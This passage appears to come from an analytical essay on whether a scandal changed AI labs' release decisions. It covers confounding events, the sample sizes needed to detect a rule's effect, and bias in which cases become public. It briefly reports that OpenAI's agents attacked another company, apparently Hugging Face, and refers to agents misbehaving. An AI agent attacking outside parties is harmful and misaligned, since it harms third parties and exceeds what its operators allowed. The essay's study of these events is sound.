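So much changed between February and September that the effect of the scandal can't be isolated. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the government had begun to control releases. OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace, which may have made each less afraid that the other would rush ahead. OpenAI also knew more about how its agents misbehave, and the two models had different faults.

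Researchers usually measure a constraint's effect by comparing many firms, some under the constraint and some not. Suppose a rule cut the chance of an early release from 60 to 30 percent, which would be a very large effect. A standard trial would need about 42 labs with the rule and 42 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only 12 developers had published safety frameworks by late 2025, and perhaps five of them compete at the frontier. Counting each release separately doesn't help much, because decisions by the same leadership are not independent. Decisions by different labs aren't independent either, since Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for its own.

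The cases that become public are also a biased sample. A shelved model becomes known if the lab announces it, as OpenAI did. If a lab quietly drops a plan, or decides that an ambiguous test result is reassuring, outsiders may never hear of it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents announced caution relative to convenient readings of test results.

Internal lab records would help more than a few additional episodes in deciding between these explanations. If OpenAI's leaders mainly discussed how regulators and the press would react to GPT-6.1 Astra, that would favour the penalty explanation, whereas arguments about what the model might do to users would favour a change in their view of the risk. California's lawsuit might reveal some such records, although it concerns the Hugging Face attack and not this release.
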